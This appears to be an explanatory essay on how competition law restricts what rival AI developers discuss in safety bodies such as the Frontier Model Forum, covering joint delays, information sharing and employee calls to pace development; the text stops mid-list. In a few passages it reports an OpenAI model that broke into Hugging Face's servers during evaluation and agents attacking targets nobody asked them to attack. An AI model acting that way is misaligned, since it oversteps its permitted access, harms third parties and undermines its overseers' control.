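# Subjects that AI industry safety bodies keep off the agenda, and the safety work this excludes

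## Why competition law makes rival AI companies careful about what they discuss

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for the same customers, and several of them also work together on safety. When they meet, they avoid discussing when to release a model, whether to deploy it at all, which dangerous abilities should make a developer stop, what to charge, and whom to serve. The usual explanation is that competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain trade and has no general exception for good motives.

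In an invented case, two rival laboratories, Alder and Birch, each plan to release a new model in the same month. A safety researcher at Alder finds that Alder's model gives a novice usable help with growing a dangerous virus. Birch's model probably has the same ability, so she drafts a message to her counterpart there proposing that both laboratories wait eight weeks while they build safeguards. Alder's in-house lawyer reads the draft and tells her not to send it. The lawyer says Alder can delay its own model for as long as it likes, but nobody at Alder may discuss either model's release date with Birch.

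The names are made up, but the caution is not. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes employees of leading developers who, off the record, frequently name their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not collaborating more. (The article's two writers had drafted a legislative proposal on the subject, so they are not neutral.)

Companies can also meet in a safety body, an organisation in which competing AI companies work together on safety. Antitrust law treats a conversation inside such a body much as it treats the researcher's message to her friend. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. "Frontier model" is the industry's name for a model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The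 Forum supports outside safety research and has an arrangement for members to share information about risks. Its members do not include SpaceXAI or any startups. The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, also includes universities and civil society groups. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, writes shared tests, and the Coalition for Secure AI works on security practice. ProMarket also describes plans for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, which would pass on warnings about security threats.

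### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 American statute that matters most here, outlaws any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade. All three involve people acting together, so a plaintiff has to show that two or more independent companies agreed to something. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a Justice Department manual on criminal cases that calls agreement "the key element". An understanding is enough, even if the companies sign no contract and never carry out the plan. If Alder and Birch agreed to wait and both then released early, they would still have made the agreement.

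Section 1 does not apply to the eight-week delay if Alder's managers read the test results and decide by themselves to wait, because Alder has not made an agreement with anyone. This is true however much customers dislike the delay.

Birch might then read about Alder's delay in the newspaper and decide to wait too. That is parallel conduct, which is lawful on its own. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint based on telephone companies having all stayed out of one another's territories, because the facts fitted independent choice as well as conspiracy. But courts do let plaintiffs prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence, including conduct that would make no commercial sense unless the rival did the same. Holding back a finished model while a competitor might launch is close to a textbook example. If the two companies' safety staff also met the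 week before, a plaintiff could begin to build a case.

If Alder instead gives Birch information without asking for a promise, the legal risk depends on what the information is. A description of the virus problem and the test that revealed it is technical, and Birch can use it to make its own model safer. Alder's launch date is competitively sensitive information, meaning that a rival can use it to predict what Alder will do and adjust. Courts generally judge an exchange of information by its effects on competition, and they may also treat it as evidence of an unwritten agreement. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (the two federal antitrust agencies) have long held that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns", partly because such information is so technical, but they have given no similar assurance about launch dates.

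The researcher's draft message goes further because it proposes a joint delay. If Birch writes back "fine, eight weeks", the two laboratories have an agreement, and the legal question becomes whether it unreasonably restrains trade.

OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a commitment only to stop competing could pass as OpenAI's own decision rather than an agreement with a rival. Assistance is harder to describe that way, because the other project would presumably have to consent, and the charter speaks of working out details in "case-by-case agreements". The clause is so vague that it may never take effect, but it shows how readily a promise of restraint becomes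 an agreement once a rival has a part in it.

### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Courts have long read Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, since every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would ban them all. They have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

Some kinds of agreement are per se illegal, which means that once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the court condemns it without considering why the defendants made it. Price-fixing is the standard example. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. In current practice, the plaintiff first shows a substantial harm to competition. The defendants then offer a reason why the arrangement helps competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement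 would have achieved the same benefit. Courts can use an intermediate test, called a "quick look", when a restraint is so plainly harmful that they can skip most of the market analysis.

An output restriction is an agreement among rivals to make, develop or sell less, or later, than each would alone. It belongs with price-fixing because customers pay more or go without when all the rivals hold back supply. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements per se. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a coordinated pause, in which several developers halt development or release on shared conditions, has this form.

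The football case also contains the best argument against automatic condemnation. The Court did not apply the per se rule because a league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some restraints, such as the rules of play. Courts may also decline to apply the rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. An AI company could argue that courts have little experience with rivals delaying a product because it might help someone make a weapon. It could not easily argue that AI models need joint restraints to exist, since each laboratory sells its models without any. Avoiding the per se rule would also not guarantee a win, since the college football association still lost under the rule of reason.

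A group boycott is an agreement among rivals not to deal with a particular customer or competitor. An agreement between Alder and Birch to cut off a cloud company that hosts unsafe models would be one. The law on boycotts is less settled than the law on agreements to limit output. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the per se rule has covered only some boycotts, typically those in which the participants have market power or control something the target needs to compete. Large AI developers could well fit that description. Each developer can generally still refuse a customer on its own.

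### The engineers' safety defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether safety can justify an agreement of this kind. Almost every lawyer who writes about AI safety agreements cites the case.

The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics, in a section adopted in 1964, banned competitive bidding. Until a client had chosen an engineer, members could not give the client any figure that would allow a price comparison. The client chose on background and reputation, then negotiated a fee. If the talks failed, the client could drop that engineer and start again with another. If a client insisted on bids, the engineer was supposed to try to change the client's mind, and to withdraw if that failed. Although the Society set no fees, the government sued it in 1972, arguing that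 the ban suppressed price competition.

The Society replied that competitive bidding would endanger the public. It said that designing a sound and efficient structure takes testing and calculation, which cost money, so an engineer who had cut his price to win a job would be tempted to skip some of that work. Clients who always took the lowest bid would also end up with less able engineers, and the public would use the resulting bridges and buildings.

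The trial court made no finding on whether any of this was true because it thought the question irrelevant. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether that was right, and agreed. In his opinion, which the legal publisher Justia reproduces in full, Justice Stevens conceded that competition may lead some suppliers to sell defective work and that a careful buyer might reasonably care more about quality than price, but he rejected the Society's defense. Under the rule of reason, he wrote, courts do not consider every reasonable argument for an agreement, only whether it promotes or suppresses competition. Whether competition is good for a particular industry is a matter for Congress, which has exempted some industries, such as farm cooperatives and insurance.

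The safety defence even weakened the Society's case. A ban on bidding could protect quality only by keeping prices from falling, so the Society was in effect admitting that the ban worked as the government alleged. Stevens called the defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also didn't matter that engineers' mistakes can kill people, because cars, drugs and aircraft parts can too, and an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

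The usual case for a joint delay is that competition to ship first tempts developers to cut corners on safety, so they should agree not to compete on speed. This is close to the engineers' argument about fees, which the Court refused to consider.

The lower courts also barred the Society from adopting any official opinion, policy statement or guideline that even implied competitive bidding was unethical. The Supreme Court upheld that order, though Chief Justice Burger dissented on this point on free speech grounds. The order followed a proven violation, so it does not mean that an industry association may never voice an opinion about competition. But a lawyer who has read it will be wary of letting a safety body declare that early release is irresponsible.

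### What the case leaves open for safety

The ruling leaves quite a lot of room, though less for delays than for other kinds of work. Stevens said expressly that individual decisions were not open to legal challenge. A buyer may ignore price, and a seller may refuse to quote one until he understands the job. Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in roughly the way the Society preferred, and the Court saw no conflict, because a buyer's choice to forgo bids does not entitle sellers to impose that choice on everybody.

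In a footnote, the Court adds that courts have upheld marketing restraints related to a product's safety if they have no anticompetitive effect and are reasonably ancillary to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or avoiding liability. Its example, *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), concerned a manufacturer's limits on resale by its own wholesaler, not an agreement between rivals. The Court also accepted that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" competition. A shared method of testing models for dangerous abilities could qualify as such a norm, because customers could then compare models on safety and developers would have a reason to compete on it. This argument treats safety as part of a product's quality, and the Court itself listed safety among the things that competition improves.

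In 1978, Justice Blackmun, joined only by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the Society should lose because its ban covered even sophisticated clients with simple projects. But he thought the case did not require the Court to decide whether the rule of reason could ever count benefits other than more competition, at least for the professions. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Court again refused to excuse a restraint on the ground that it serves social objectives beyond competition, citing the engineers' case.

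Felstead suggests that frontier AI may differ in kind, because its worst risks would fall on people who are party to no transaction. This is the strongest economic reason to treat AI separately, since a customer who chooses a safe product does not protect strangers from someone else's unsafe one. As a legal argument, it is weaker than it looks, because people who drive over a badly designed bridge did not hire the engineer either, and the Court explicitly considered harm to "the public at large". AI could cause harm on a larger scale, but no precedent establishes how large the harm would have to be to justify different treatment.

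Specialists disagree about how much this matters in practice. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement among AI firms to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. One answered that the engineers' case "arguably" precluded weighing lost competition against safety, and that doing so was a bad idea anyway. Another thought that ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could "handle the current need for legitimate cooperation". Both may be right, about different kinds of cooperation. Joint testing and warnings about specific dangers rarely require firms to compete less, but a joint delay always does, and the first expert's reading of the case is the better one there.

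### Why lawyers hold back even from cases they would probably win

Companies would likely win a lawsuit over much of what their safety staff want to discuss. In-house lawyers still say no, because a company can lose a great deal even in a lawsuit it wins, and because others besides the federal government can sue.

Private parties bring most American antitrust suits. A plaintiff who wins recovers three times its actual loss, known as treble damages, plus its legal fees. Customers can sue together in a class action, which combines many small losses into a large claim. If a court found that a joint delay had cost each of ten million subscribers four dollars' worth of service, the loss would be $40 million and the award $120 million. Each company in the agreement would be liable for the whole sum, with no right under federal law to make the others pay their share, so the least culpable company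 could end up paying the full award. Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

State attorneys general can also sue, either under federal law on behalf of their residents or under their own states' antitrust laws. Informal reassurance from federal officials does not bind them. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges under Section 1, but in practice it reserves them for plain cartel conduct such as price-fixing.

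Company lawyers also have a personal reason to be cautious. If a lawyer approves a conversation and a lawsuit follows, everyone knows who made the decision. If she forbids it and a rival's model later causes harm that the conversation might have prevented, probably nobody will trace the harm back to her. Reviewing each proposed contact also takes time, and Just Security notes that the prospect of a slow, fact-heavy review can stop busy researchers from asking at all. When companies avoid lawful cooperation because they fear a lawsuit, the loss is called a chilling effect.

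Lawyers could once rely on the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in April 2000. The guidelines explained how enforcers analysed joint projects and defined "safety zones" for those unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew them on 11 December 2024. In a joint statement, they said that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements, risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes, and failed to address technologies such as artificial intelligence. They advised businesses to read the statutes and the case law. The FTC reported that its commissioners voted 3–2, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting. Commissioner Bedoya defended the withdrawal and looked forward to new guidance from the next administration. The law firm ArentFox Schiff pointed out that the agencies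 had already dropped their older safe harbours for information sharing in 2023.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market research group, complained that nothing replaced the guidelines, and the agencies did not open an inquiry into new ones until February 2026. Companies may have lost little protection on the subjects that safety bodies avoid. The general safety zone covered collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of the market, and the one for research required at least three comparable independent research efforts outside the collaboration. A pact among the leading AI developers would struggle to meet either condition, and neither zone protected agreements that were per se illegal. The withdrawal did more damage to ordinary cooperation, such as joint research and technical exchange, for which lawyers could previously cite official guidance.

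The enforcers' current attitude is hard to judge. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted to keep the guidelines. But in September 2026 he questioned whether AI companies are sincere when they ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

### European Union law

The same companies sell in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. It specifically mentions agreements to limit production or technical development, so its wording covers a joint delay even more plainly than Section 1 does. Unlike the Sherman Act, it has a written exemption for agreements that improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, provided they give consumers a fair share of the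 benefit, go no further than necessary and do not eliminate competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines, which explain how it applies the article to agreements among competitors, merely receiving a rival's sensitive plans without objecting can amount to a concerted practice. The guidelines' chapter on sustainability agreements allows benefits to society at large to count if consumers in the affected market substantially share in them. Companies might use the same reasoning to defend a safety agreement, though the chapter was not written with AI in mind. They would have to prove each condition, and would risk fines of up to a tenth of worldwide turnover if they failed. They are unlikely to find much sympathy for the premise that rivalry is the danger, since the EU's top competition enforcer argued in September 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk, according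 to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

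## What the safety bodies' written rules forbid and what they work on instead

The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to publish an antitrust policy. In 2026 its website menu lists a privacy policy and terms of use but no competition rules, and its account of its own governance covers its board, its funding and its policy of not lobbying. Six rivals who meet regularly almost certainly have instructions from their lawyers, but outsiders cannot read them. The claim that the Forum keeps release dates off its agenda is probably right, but it is an inference from the law, the rules of similar bodies and the subjects on which the Forum does publish.

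Partnership on AI, whose industry partners include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, does not appear to publish a policy either. It arguably has less need of one, because companies can discuss some of its work at length without mentioning product launches. The work in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes, for example, guidelines on involving affected people when companies handle demographic data.

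MLCommons also seems to have no public policy, but as a precaution it has filed notices with the Attorney General and the FTC since September 2020 under a 1993 statute on joint research. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* records a February 2025 filing that added members. Anyone who sues over the joint work covered by these notices can generally recover only their actual loss, rather than three times that amount. The statute would not protect an agreement on launch dates, because it excludes most agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products. It also excludes exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices that the joint work does not reasonably require.

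### What the Linux Foundation and OASIS prohibit

The Linux Foundation and OASIS, which host other groups' projects, have the most detailed public rules. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, including the Open Source Security Foundation and the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded in 2025. OASIS is a standards organisation that hosts the Coalition for Secure AI.

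The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Policy*, last amended in October 2007, lists ten subjects that participants must not discuss "in fact or appearance". They include companies' prices, discounts, costs and market shares, changes in the industry's production or capacity, and bids. Participants also may not discuss customers or suppliers in ways that might influence how firms treat them. Another item covers individual companies' plans for the "design, characteristics, production, distribution, marketing or introduction dates of particular products". An AI model is a product, so participants may not discuss when a company plans to release one. Linux Foundation Europe applies the same prohibitions to meetings of the projects it hosts.

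OASIS's antitrust rules apply less directly to the Coalition for Secure AI. Neither the coalition's *CoSAI Charter* (2024) nor its governance rules contain an antitrust clause. But the coalition is what OASIS calls an Open Project, and OASIS's *Policies & Guidelines* page lists the antitrust guidelines among the terms of the membership agreement for such projects. When the board of OASIS (2008) adopted the guidelines, it changed "Policy" in their title to "Guidelines", but this makes little difference to a company that has signed the agreement.

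A staff handbook summarises OASIS's *Antitrust Guidelines* in five items: product pricing, distribution methods, division of markets, allocation of customers or suppliers, and "any other topic that would be inappropriate for competitors to discuss". The table compares this summary with the Linux Foundation's full text.

| Subject | Linux Foundation | OASIS (staff summary) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Named, with discounts, margins and terms of sale | Named |
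| Costs | Named | Only under the general ban |
| Output | Named, as production, capacity and inventories | Only under the general ban |
| Release timing | Named, as introduction dates | Only under the general ban |
| Deployment | Not named; follows from the ban on plans for production, distribution and marketing | Not named; follows in part from the ban on distribution methods |
| Capability thresholds | Not named; follows only where a threshold reveals product plans or strategy | Not named; only under the general ban |
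| Whom to serve | Named, as customers and territories | Named, as allocation of customers and markets |
| General ban | Confidential or sensitive business plans or strategy | Anything else unsuitable for competitors |

Neither column names capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. The Linux Foundation's list may cover them, depending on how much a speaker discloses. Suppose an engineer from Alder, the invented laboratory, tells a meeting that Alder adds safeguards once a model can help a novice grow a virus. If Alder has already published that rule, as most leading developers have published theirs, she has revealed no plan. If she adds that Alder expects its next model to reach that threshold in March and would then hold it back, she has disclosed a launch plan, which the policy explicitly forbids.

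The OASIS catch-all is circular, since it forbids whatever competitors ought not to discuss. In practice, whoever is running the meeting decides what that covers and has good reason to cut discussion off early.

These rules also go further than the law. The Linux Foundation describes its policy as conservative and says it isn't meant to create duties beyond those in the statutes. Read literally, its ban on discussing plans for a product's "characteristics" might stop Alder's researcher from warning Birch that an unreleased model gives dangerous help with virology. She could reasonably reply that a test result is not a plan, but a cautious lawyer might not want to rely on that argument. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share this sort of information, so the Linux Foundation's list is not a reliable guide to what the Forum allows.

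Under the Linux Foundation's rules on technical standards, working groups may write requirements for products, but adoption must be voluntary. Participants may not agree to keep anyone from using a different standard, and may not try "directly or indirectly" to prevent a firm from selling a product that doesn't conform. Even if a working group wrote an excellent safety test for AI models, its members could not act together to keep an untested model off the market. Groups must also publish proposed requirements, consider comments from outsiders who might be affected, and leave commercial terms alone.

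Safety bodies can leave subjects off their agendas for reasons other than competition law. The coalition's charter also excludes misinformation, bias, hateful content, phishing and the generation of malware, none of which is an antitrust problem. It excludes them because the founders wanted to work on the security of AI systems, not on the content that models produce. A safety body can avoid a subject because another body handles it, because its members disagree, or because they would find it embarrassing, and outsiders can mistake these reasons for legal caution.

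### How a meeting stays within the rules

A host organisation polices its members' conversations partly because it can be liable for them. The Linux Foundation's policy states that a trade association may be liable even for acts of its members that it did not authorise. This presumably refers to *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), which concerned the Society's widely used safety code for boilers. An executive of a company that made boiler safety devices held a senior position on the committee responsible for part of the code, and he helped arrange an official reply suggesting that a new competitor's device did not comply. His company's salespeople then showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the Society liable although it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. An AI safety body would take a similar risk if it issued an opinion drafted by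 one developer's rivals about that developer's model.

As an ordinary precaution, Linux Foundation participants must keep to an agenda prepared in advance, which gives lawyers a chance to remove a subject before anyone raises it. One agenda of LF Networking, a group of Linux Foundation networking projects, has starting the recording first, then the antitrust policy, and later an update on a white paper about AI. A Linux Foundation slide for project meetings lists the forbidden subjects on one page and adds "output" to the policy's "production" and "capacity".

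Antitrust lawyers often advise associations to have counsel in the room when competitors meet, but the published rules require less. Linux Foundation members must consult their own lawyers about antitrust questions, and the Foundation discusses proposed programmes with counsel before carrying them out. OASIS relies on its staff, who must step in as soon as a conversation drifts towards a forbidden subject and then document the incident. The handbook also forbids the same subjects at social events.

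Participants in Linux Foundation meetings must also insist on accurate minutes. If a plaintiff later cites a meeting as evidence of a secret agreement, minutes that record two hours on test design help the defence. The Coalition for Secure AI goes further. Under its *CoSAI TSC and Workstream Governance* (2024), the leaders of each working group set agendas and take minutes, and the groups' mailing lists have public archives. These records can also help a plaintiff. OASIS's *Statement of Privacy Practices* (2018) warns that OASIS generally does not delete archived messages, so a careless remark about a rival's launch would stay in the archive.

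If a discussion strays into a forbidden subject, a Linux Foundation participant has to protest, leave if it continues, and have the protest recorded in the minutes. Suppose Birch's engineer mentions at a meeting on virology tests that his company might wait until June. Alder's engineer should object at once. If he carries on, she should walk out and make sure the minutes show why. She should do this even if it looks theatrical, because a court may treat someone who stays and listens as having gone along with the plan.

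People occasionally invoke the rules in public. In June 2008, on a mailing list where volunteers were discussing a proposed OASIS committee, Rob (2008) objected to suggestions that the group act on a particular company's competitive position. "We can't even discuss that," he wrote, and linked to the antitrust policy. He did not object to firms competing hard on their products while cooperating on the standard.

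Competitors can also make sensitive figures safer to share by combining them or letting them age. The published texts above do not set out a procedure for this. The best-known procedure came from the federal agencies' 1996 statements on health care, withdrawn in 2023. A third party had to run the survey, using data more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each statistic, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it, and the result had to be too general for anyone to identify a single provider's prices.

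This would not work well for frontier AI, because there are so few companies. If three laboratories average the number of weeks they spend on testing before release, each can subtract its own figure and learn the average of the other two. With two laboratories, each learns the other's figure exactly. Waiting three months to share data may be fine for statistics about testing, but a warning about a way round a model's safeguards probably wouldn't still be useful by then.

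### What the Forum publishes and shares

In a 2007 paper for the OECD, the US antitrust agencies described most of what trade associations do as helpful to competition or neutral, and gave safety standards and joint information-gathering as examples. The Frontier Model Forum's work is mostly of this kind. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists technical reports on frontier AI frameworks (developers' written plans for managing the most severe risks), more than $10 million in research grants through a partner fund, and an agreement among members to exchange information.

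Members signed that agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, it covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let somebody defeat a model's safeguards, for example a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden) or poisoned training data.
- Threats include the people who attack models and the methods they use.
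- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting autonomously.

All three are technical. The list does not include launch dates, prices or commercial plans, and it does not provide for members to act together on what they learn.

The Forum's private channel is hard to reconcile with the openness that reassures the Linux Foundation and OASIS. Public archives help to show that nobody made a secret deal, but no responsible developer would post a working jailbreak in one. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* has experts review even its public work on cyber threats before publication, in case any of it would help attackers. The Linux Foundation's policy requires it to give non-members access to its materials on reasonable terms if they would otherwise suffer a significant competitive disadvantage.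 The Forum, however, shares its confidential warnings among members, and whether a developer's models count for membership depends on how well they perform, so a small developer may miss a warning that its larger rivals receive.

The Forum's publications show the line between describing a danger and deciding jointly what to do about it. The Forum cites the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses, as one result of its research funding. In the April 2025 paper that introduced the test, expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. The Forum can describe the test, explain how to run it, and print the scores. Adding a hypothetical sentence such as "Members will not release a model that scores above 40 per cent until they have added safeguards"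 would turn the measurement into an agreement about output, though each developer remains free to adopt that rule for itself.

The description of the information-sharing agreement ends by defining capabilities of concern as those with "the potential to cause large-scale harm to society". A member can report such a capability, and each recipient can test its own model and decide alone what to do. The agreement would contain a coordinated pause if it also committed recipients to hold back comparable models while they checked them.

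The same boundary applies to sharing information about threats, except that the joint decision would concern customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* allows members to share online identifiers, prompts and timestamps connected with suspected misuse, and it limits the use of any personal data to safety and security purposes. Alder may tell Birch that an account has been asking for help with a nerve agent, and Birch may then look for the same person among its own users and ban them. If both promise in advance to ban anyone whom either reports, they have agreed not to deal with particular customers, which is the form of a group boycott. A court might well uphold a narrow agreement about people trying to make poisons, but it would have to review that agreement, whereas separate decisions to ban would involve no agreement to review. Companies are unsure of the boundary here too.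 The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, cites an April 2026 press report that the Forum's members were uncertain what they could lawfully share about rivals copying their models.

The term "best practice" makes the boundary harder to find. The Forum aims to identify best practices, and a report that recommends careful testing before deployment does more than describe what developers do, but it doesn't obviously restrict anyone. If the tests take six weeks and every member promises to complete them, though, the members have agreed to something that delays their products. They could defend the agreement as a quality standard with a delay as a side effect, and a court would probably look at whether the tests needed six weeks. A recommendation that each developer may adopt, change or ignore is much safer legally, but it is also much weaker because a developer in a hurry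 can skip the tests.

Companies have the least time to settle these questions in an emergency. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, treats the three activities in its title separately. Incident reporting usually runs one way, from companies to an authority after the event. Incident response happens in real time and can run in several directions, and the brief defines it as a "coordinated process of containing, mitigating, and recovering from an incident". The coordination it describes is among a company's own teams and the affected parties, which raises no antitrust problem when one laboratory withdraws its own faulty model. If the same flaw affects Alder and Birch, their engineers can exchange the technical details within the hour under the Forum's agreement. But if both companies promised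 to take their models offline until they had fixed the flaw, they would be making a joint decision about supply, and none of the Forum's three published categories provides for one.

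## Release timing, deployment and the pace of development

A company with a new AI model has to decide when to release it, whether to deploy it at all, and how fast to develop the next one. People use words such as "pause" and "slowdown" for all three, although a delay in one may not affect the others.

Release timing is when a company releases a finished model. Alder might have its model ready in March and put it on sale in May, after eight weeks of work on safeguards. Deployment means putting a model to use, including use by the company's own staff. Alder could decide never to sell the model but still have it write code for its successor. Outsiders would then see a cautious company while its research sped up. The pace of development is the rate at which a company makes its models more capable. It depends on how much computing power and research effort the company commits, and increasingly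 on how much of the research its existing models do.

The difference matters for safety because a model can do harm before it is released. In mid-2026, while OpenAI was evaluating one of its models, the model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Delaying the model's release would not have prevented the break-in.

### Why a joint delay resembles an output restriction

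If Alder and Birch agree to hold back their finished models for eight weeks, their customers go without products that competition would have given them during that time. If they agree never to release the models, customers lose the products altogether. An agreement to develop more slowly takes nothing off the market immediately, but customers later get weaker models than they would have had, probably at the same price.

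An agreement to limit internal use of a model is harder to classify. No customer buys a model that stays inside the company, so Alder could argue that keeping its own staff from using it does not restrict output. A plaintiff would answer that the model is a research tool, and that rivals who agree to give it up are agreeing to compete less on their next products.

The nearest precedents come from the car industry. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the theory. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be holding back a dangerous technology, not one that protected the public as the carmakers'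 did. That difference might well affect whether a prosecutor brings a case, but the *Professional Engineers* decision leaves a judge little room to consider it.

Alder's researcher can avoid most of this by sending Birch only a description of the flaw and a test for it. Birch can then decide for itself whether to add a filter, wait a year or ship tomorrow. If Birch waits, the warning will have caused the delay, but the companies will not have agreed to it.

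### Giving the government 90 days

A harder example is a 2026 executive order that, according to Just Security, calls for a "voluntary" 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. Just Security adds that officials had reportedly considered 90 days. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) appears to discuss the same order, which it describes as covering AI innovation and security and dates to 1 June. Several companies might think 30 days is too short and want to give officials 90.

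Alder can do this on its own. It can publish and explain its policy, and urge the government to ask every developer for the same. Birch can read and copy the policy. But if Birch stays at 30 days and both models are ready at the same time, Birch's model will go on sale 60 days before Alder's, so Alder would like a promise from Birch first.

The two companies cannot safely make that promise to each other, because it would set the earliest date either could sell. They should not share handover dates either, because anyone who knows that officials will receive Birch's model on 1 March and keep it for 90 days can work out that Birch will launch around the end of May.

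Alder might try to get round this by announcing that it will give 90 days if Birch does. At least one developer has made a broader offer of this kind. The legal affairs site Lawfare quotes a market-leading company that expects to slow or suspend its own work if its closest rivals do so "in a verifiable manner". The FTC can act against an offer even if nobody accepts it and no agreement is formed. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had used an investor call to set out the terms on which the company would stop competing with its only rival for customers.

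Official approval gives companies less protection than they might expect, even when the government wants the access. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials knew about the programme. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by officials would not have given the companies immunity.

The government could avoid the problem by requiring 90 days from every company. It could also ask each company separately, as long as officials did not carry messages between them. If an official told Birch that Alder would agree only if Birch did, a plaintiff could argue that the two rivals had made a deal through the official.

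Companies might also want officials to test models earlier than just before release, but Just Security predicts that antitrust fears would prevent them from arranging this jointly too. Such an arrangement looks easier to defend, since testing a half-trained model need not delay anything. A careful lawyer would still want the companies to state in writing that they had made no promises to one another about launch dates.

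### The July employee statement

In the summer of 2026, industry leaders began to publicly discuss slowing down. OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It could do so without consulting a rival. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

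On 28 July about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting a deliberate pace.

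The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for mechanisms they could use later, not for a slowdown now. They also addressed the statement to a government and made no promises to one another. This makes it about as safe as a joint statement by rivals' employees on this subject can be.

Some signatories added personal comments that would trouble an antitrust lawyer more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like laboratories to "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", even before the government gets involved. Competitors who did that would have to discuss how each might slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is close to the motive a plaintiff would want to prove.

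### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

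He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models, rather than halt, but would take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would be worthwhile.

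Amodei's plan had three steps, which raise different legal questions:

- Embedded evaluators are outside experts with the same kind of access as employees, who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone, so it needed no agreement with a rival.
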